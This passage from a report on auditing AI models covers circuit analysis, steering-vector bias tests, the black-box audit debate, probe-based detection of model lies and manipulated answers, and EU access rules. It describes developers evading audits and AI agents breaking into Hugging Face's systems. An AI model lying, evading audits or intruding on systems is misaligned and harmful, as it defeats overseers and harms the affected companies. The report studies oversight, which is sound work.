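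The researchers then compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as additions with two or three numbers, across three language models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked for the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, which could mean that one mechanism includes the other or that they partly overlap. In the remaining 7, neither did. Changing an object's position in the list of boxes caused one of the largest drops in faithfulness. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

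Finally, Rai and colleagues tested whether clustering could find such differences without labels. They clustered the prompts by the connections that contributed most to each answer. In the 7 pairs where neither circuit worked for the other variant, the clusters largely separated the two variants. But the circuits found on the clusters clearly specialised in different variants in only 4 of the 7 pairs, compared with 2 when the prompts were divided at random. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. The researchers had also set the number of clusters to the number of variants, which an auditor would not normally know.

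They treat the clusters as hypotheses about the model's mechanisms. Groups based on internal activity bear more directly on how a model calculates its answers than groups based on appearance do, but an auditor still has to test them.

### Several mechanisms can fit one network

Even complete access to a network may leave more than one account of how it works. Méloux et al. demonstrate this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computes XOR, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A program could calculate this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

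The network had two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) with three neurons each. The researchers removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer on their own. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical steps such as "and" and "or". On average, a circuit had 536 consistent readings.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for neurons that matched each algorithm's steps. Neurons counted as a match only if changing them had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm. Both algorithms had matches, 159 in total, in different parts of the network. The researchers could see and change any number in the network, but they still couldn't narrow the explanation to one algorithm.

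Larger networks had more possible explanations. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The number fell when a network had to compute several functions at once, but levelled off after four functions. This suggests that more demanding tasks allow fewer rival explanations.

These are toy networks, and many of the explanations may differ only in details that would not matter to an auditor. The researchers acknowledge that large language models may behave differently. But when they trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

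*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studies this question in five language models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. After "A B C D", some unrelated words and "A B C" again, the model should continue with "D". The researchers used five sets of words, four at different levels from rare to common and one that mixed all four levels. They searched for a circuit three times for each model and word set, which produced 75 circuits.

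The circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, but those that appeared only in the rare-word circuits also helped with common words. The difference is therefore not good evidence that the models handled the words differently. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of the performance. Repeating the search with words of the same frequency also produced different circuits that did the same job. The researchers conclude that the search method picks one of many interchangeable circuits.

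To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six of these networks, they switched parts off and confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts, and their tests detected the difference.

This partly answers the problem that Méloux and his co-authors raise. It confirms that one behaviour can have many valid circuits in much larger networks, but suggests that these circuits need not be rival explanations. It does not determine which algorithm the interchangeable circuits carry out, and the same circuit might still have several interpretations. The study also compared only connections between whole model components, so it could have missed differences inside a component.

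A model may have treated two applicants the same way even if their circuits differ, so an auditor should test each applicant's circuit on the other's input, as Rai and colleagues did with their variants. The auditor should also check which connections the test left on. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, including those outside the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, this made circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than keeping only the selected connections did.

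### Changing a concept inside the model

An auditor with internal access can also change something that isn't one of the recorded features. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) do this to test whether language models depend on gender or race when making decisions about people.

Their method needs a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that represents a concept such as gender in one layer of the model. They find it by running the model on texts that contain gendered words or stereotyped traits and occupations, and measuring how its activations differ between texts it associates with women and texts it associates with men. They then remove explicit mentions of gender from the test applications. While the model processes an application, they remove the part of its activations that lies along the steering vector, then add the vector back in a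 chosen amount, from −1 to 1.

For example, suppose a layer has only two activations and the first represents gender. The first step changes an application's activations from (3, 7) to (0, 7). The auditor then runs the rest of the model with (−1, 7) and with (1, 7). If the model rates the applicant as a good credit risk in one case and a bad one in the other, its decision depends on this internal representation of gender, since the application is the same in both.

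The researchers tried this on four simulated tasks: judging criminal trials, scoring credit, admitting students to college and diagnosing patients. They report that the models' decisions consistently depended substantially on protected characteristics, even when changing the words in the application suggested little or no bias.

The comparison partly reflects the weakness of the original input test. When the researchers changed the inputs in a different way, they found biases that the original word changes had missed. Query access was therefore enough to reveal at least some of the bias, once the auditor knew what to try. Steering may be most useful for showing an auditor which concepts to examine more carefully.

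An auditor also can't easily be sure what a steering vector represents. If the texts used to find it include stereotyped occupations, a model that responds to the vector may be responding to an association with nursing or engineering. That would matter to an auditor looking for proxies, but it is different from a response to gender alone. Cyberey and colleagues tested for such side effects and found that steering changed other relevant information less than their word changes did. The altered activations may still be unlike any that a real application would produce, just as an invented applicant aged 20 with 25 years of employment is unlike any real applicant.

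### The dispute over black-box audits

Whether auditors need access to a model's internals is disputed. Casper and colleagues argue that query access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can't test every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter and can miss rare failures. With queries alone, they also can't study the parts of a system separately, such as a filter that blocks certain outputs. A model may pass a simple test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the problem. Explanations based only on queries are often unreliable, and the results are little help in repairing a fault.

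mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by Cathy O'Neil, replies to these objections one by one. O'Neil's company carries out black-box audits, so she has practical experience of them and also a commercial interest in their reputation. She accepts that such audits cannot locate a fault or explain how to repair it, but says that this is not their purpose. In her view, an auditor should find out whether an algorithm is harming people and leave the repair to engineers. Auditors who were also paid to fix problems would have a reason to find problems they could fix. She considers most explanations of algorithms to be nonsense and does not mind how a model reasons as long as it consistently passes a good set of tests for discrimination.

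The two sides are partly talking about different evidence. Casper and his co-authors mean audits in which the auditor sends inputs to the model. O'Neil says she uses all the historical data she can get, which shows how the system treated actual people. This report calls that a records-only audit. Such data contain no invented inputs, and if the records are genuine, a developer cannot influence them by recognising a test. But they don't show how the system would treat kinds of applicant who have not yet applied.

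Much of the disagreement disappears once the audit question is clear. Some questions are about outcomes, such as whether a lender refuses women more often than men, or whether COMPAS wrongly labels black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. An auditor can answer these by counting, without knowing the formula or the model's internal computation. O'Neil's position is strongest here, because an auditor can establish that a model harms a group without explaining how.

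Other questions are about the reasons for a decision. An applicant may want to know whether a lender refused her because of her zip code, and a court may want to know whether a score uses race through a proxy. Counting refusals cannot answer either question. Casper and colleagues point out that people in some jurisdictions, including the European Union, may have a right to an explanation of an automated decision that harms them, and that the explanation can determine whether they are entitled to a remedy. Anyone who has to check such an explanation has to consider how the model works.

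Even a question about a model's outcomes can depend on how the model works. O'Neil's standard is that a model should pass "consistently", and past results are a good guide to future ones only if the model and the applicants stay much the same. An auditor can deal with this by repeating the count regularly, but to predict the results for a new group of applicants, the auditor would need to know something about how the model's scores depend on its inputs.

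### How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

Goyal and colleagues measured the value of internal access for three kinds of audit. In each, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to answer the audit question from the information available to the auditor. They varied the probe's size, the number of examples it received and its level of access to the audited model. At the lowest level, the probe received only the model's answers. Higher levels added the raw score or word probabilities behind the answer, then the hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one closest to the output.

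| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer return the model's answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 large language models |
| Amount of data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
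| Effect of more access | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | First hidden layer adds 0.13 to AUROC, each later one 0.01 or less |
| Effect of more data | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Helps up to about 100 queries | Adds 0.17 to AUROC without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |

AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer (or lie) a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

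The fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's predictions, so an auditor can estimate it from predictions alone. The main difficulty is getting enough of them. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, which was also more than extra access did.

Access to the weights also made little difference in the stroke-model audit. When Liu and Yang let GPT-6 Astra read the weights of two neural networks, its substitute models reached an R² of 0.951, compared with 0.947 without the weights. The substitutes only had to reproduce the networks' predictions, which Astra could obtain by querying them.

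Detecting manipulated answers required access beyond the model's yes-or-no output because the researchers designed the manipulation to look plausible. For each query, the dishonest developer found a similar input that the model put in the opposite class with about the same confidence, and returned the model's response to that input instead. A probe given only the yes-or-no answer did no better than guessing, however much data it had. Adding the raw score raised the average AUROC by 0.08, and adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised it by a further 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input added 0.05, probably because it retains the most information about which input the model actually received. Even with full access, the average AUROC was only about 0.69, which is still far from reliable.

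For lies, nearly all the benefit came from the first hidden layer given to the probe, the one closest to the output. With 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.90. With one hidden layer, it reached 0.92 from only 100 transcripts and 0.98 from 3,000. The benefit varied between models. From the text of the replies alone, the AUROC was already 0.91 for Google's Gemma but only 0.78 for Mistral, where it also kept rising as the probe was given more layers.

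These probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In the training examples, a hidden instruction had told the model to lie, so the probes may have learned to detect signs of that instruction instead of lying. For two models, the probes performed close to chance on one new kind of lie, in which the model chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, and more access made the results worse. An auditor who relies on internal signals therefore has to test them on cases unlike the training examples.

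The study shows how much access helps someone who already has many examples with known answers. For the first two tasks, the researchers trained the probe on more than 1,000 similar models whose fairness gaps or manipulated answers they knew. An auditor with a single lender's model would not have such a collection. The researchers also searched only certain probe designs, so a better method might achieve more with the same access.

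Investigators also do not always get access in the order the study assumes. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but they could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

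### What EU law lets regulators see

Companies have resisted giving regulators access to their models' internals. Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying the European Union over a draft of the AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than direct access to its source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated.

The Act as adopted in 2024 gives regulators such access only as a last resort. Under Article 74(12), providers of high-risk AI systems must give the supervising authorities full access to the documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system, as far as the authorities' work requires it. Under Article 74(13), an authority can also obtain the source code, but only if it gives reasons, needs the code to assess whether the system complies with the Act's requirements, and has either exhausted the tests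 and audits based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient.

Article 74(13) mentions source code but not weights. The code for a scorecard may contain the whole formula, but the code for a neural network can be short and generic, with most of what the network has learned stored in its weights. An authority that received only the network's code might be unable to run the model or trace how it arrived at a score.

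An authority could meet the second condition more easily for some questions than for others. Tests are normally enough to find out whether a system refuses women more often than men, so an authority would struggle to justify requesting the code for that purpose. It would have a stronger case if it needed to know how the system calculates its scores, because tests of inputs and outputs cannot show this.
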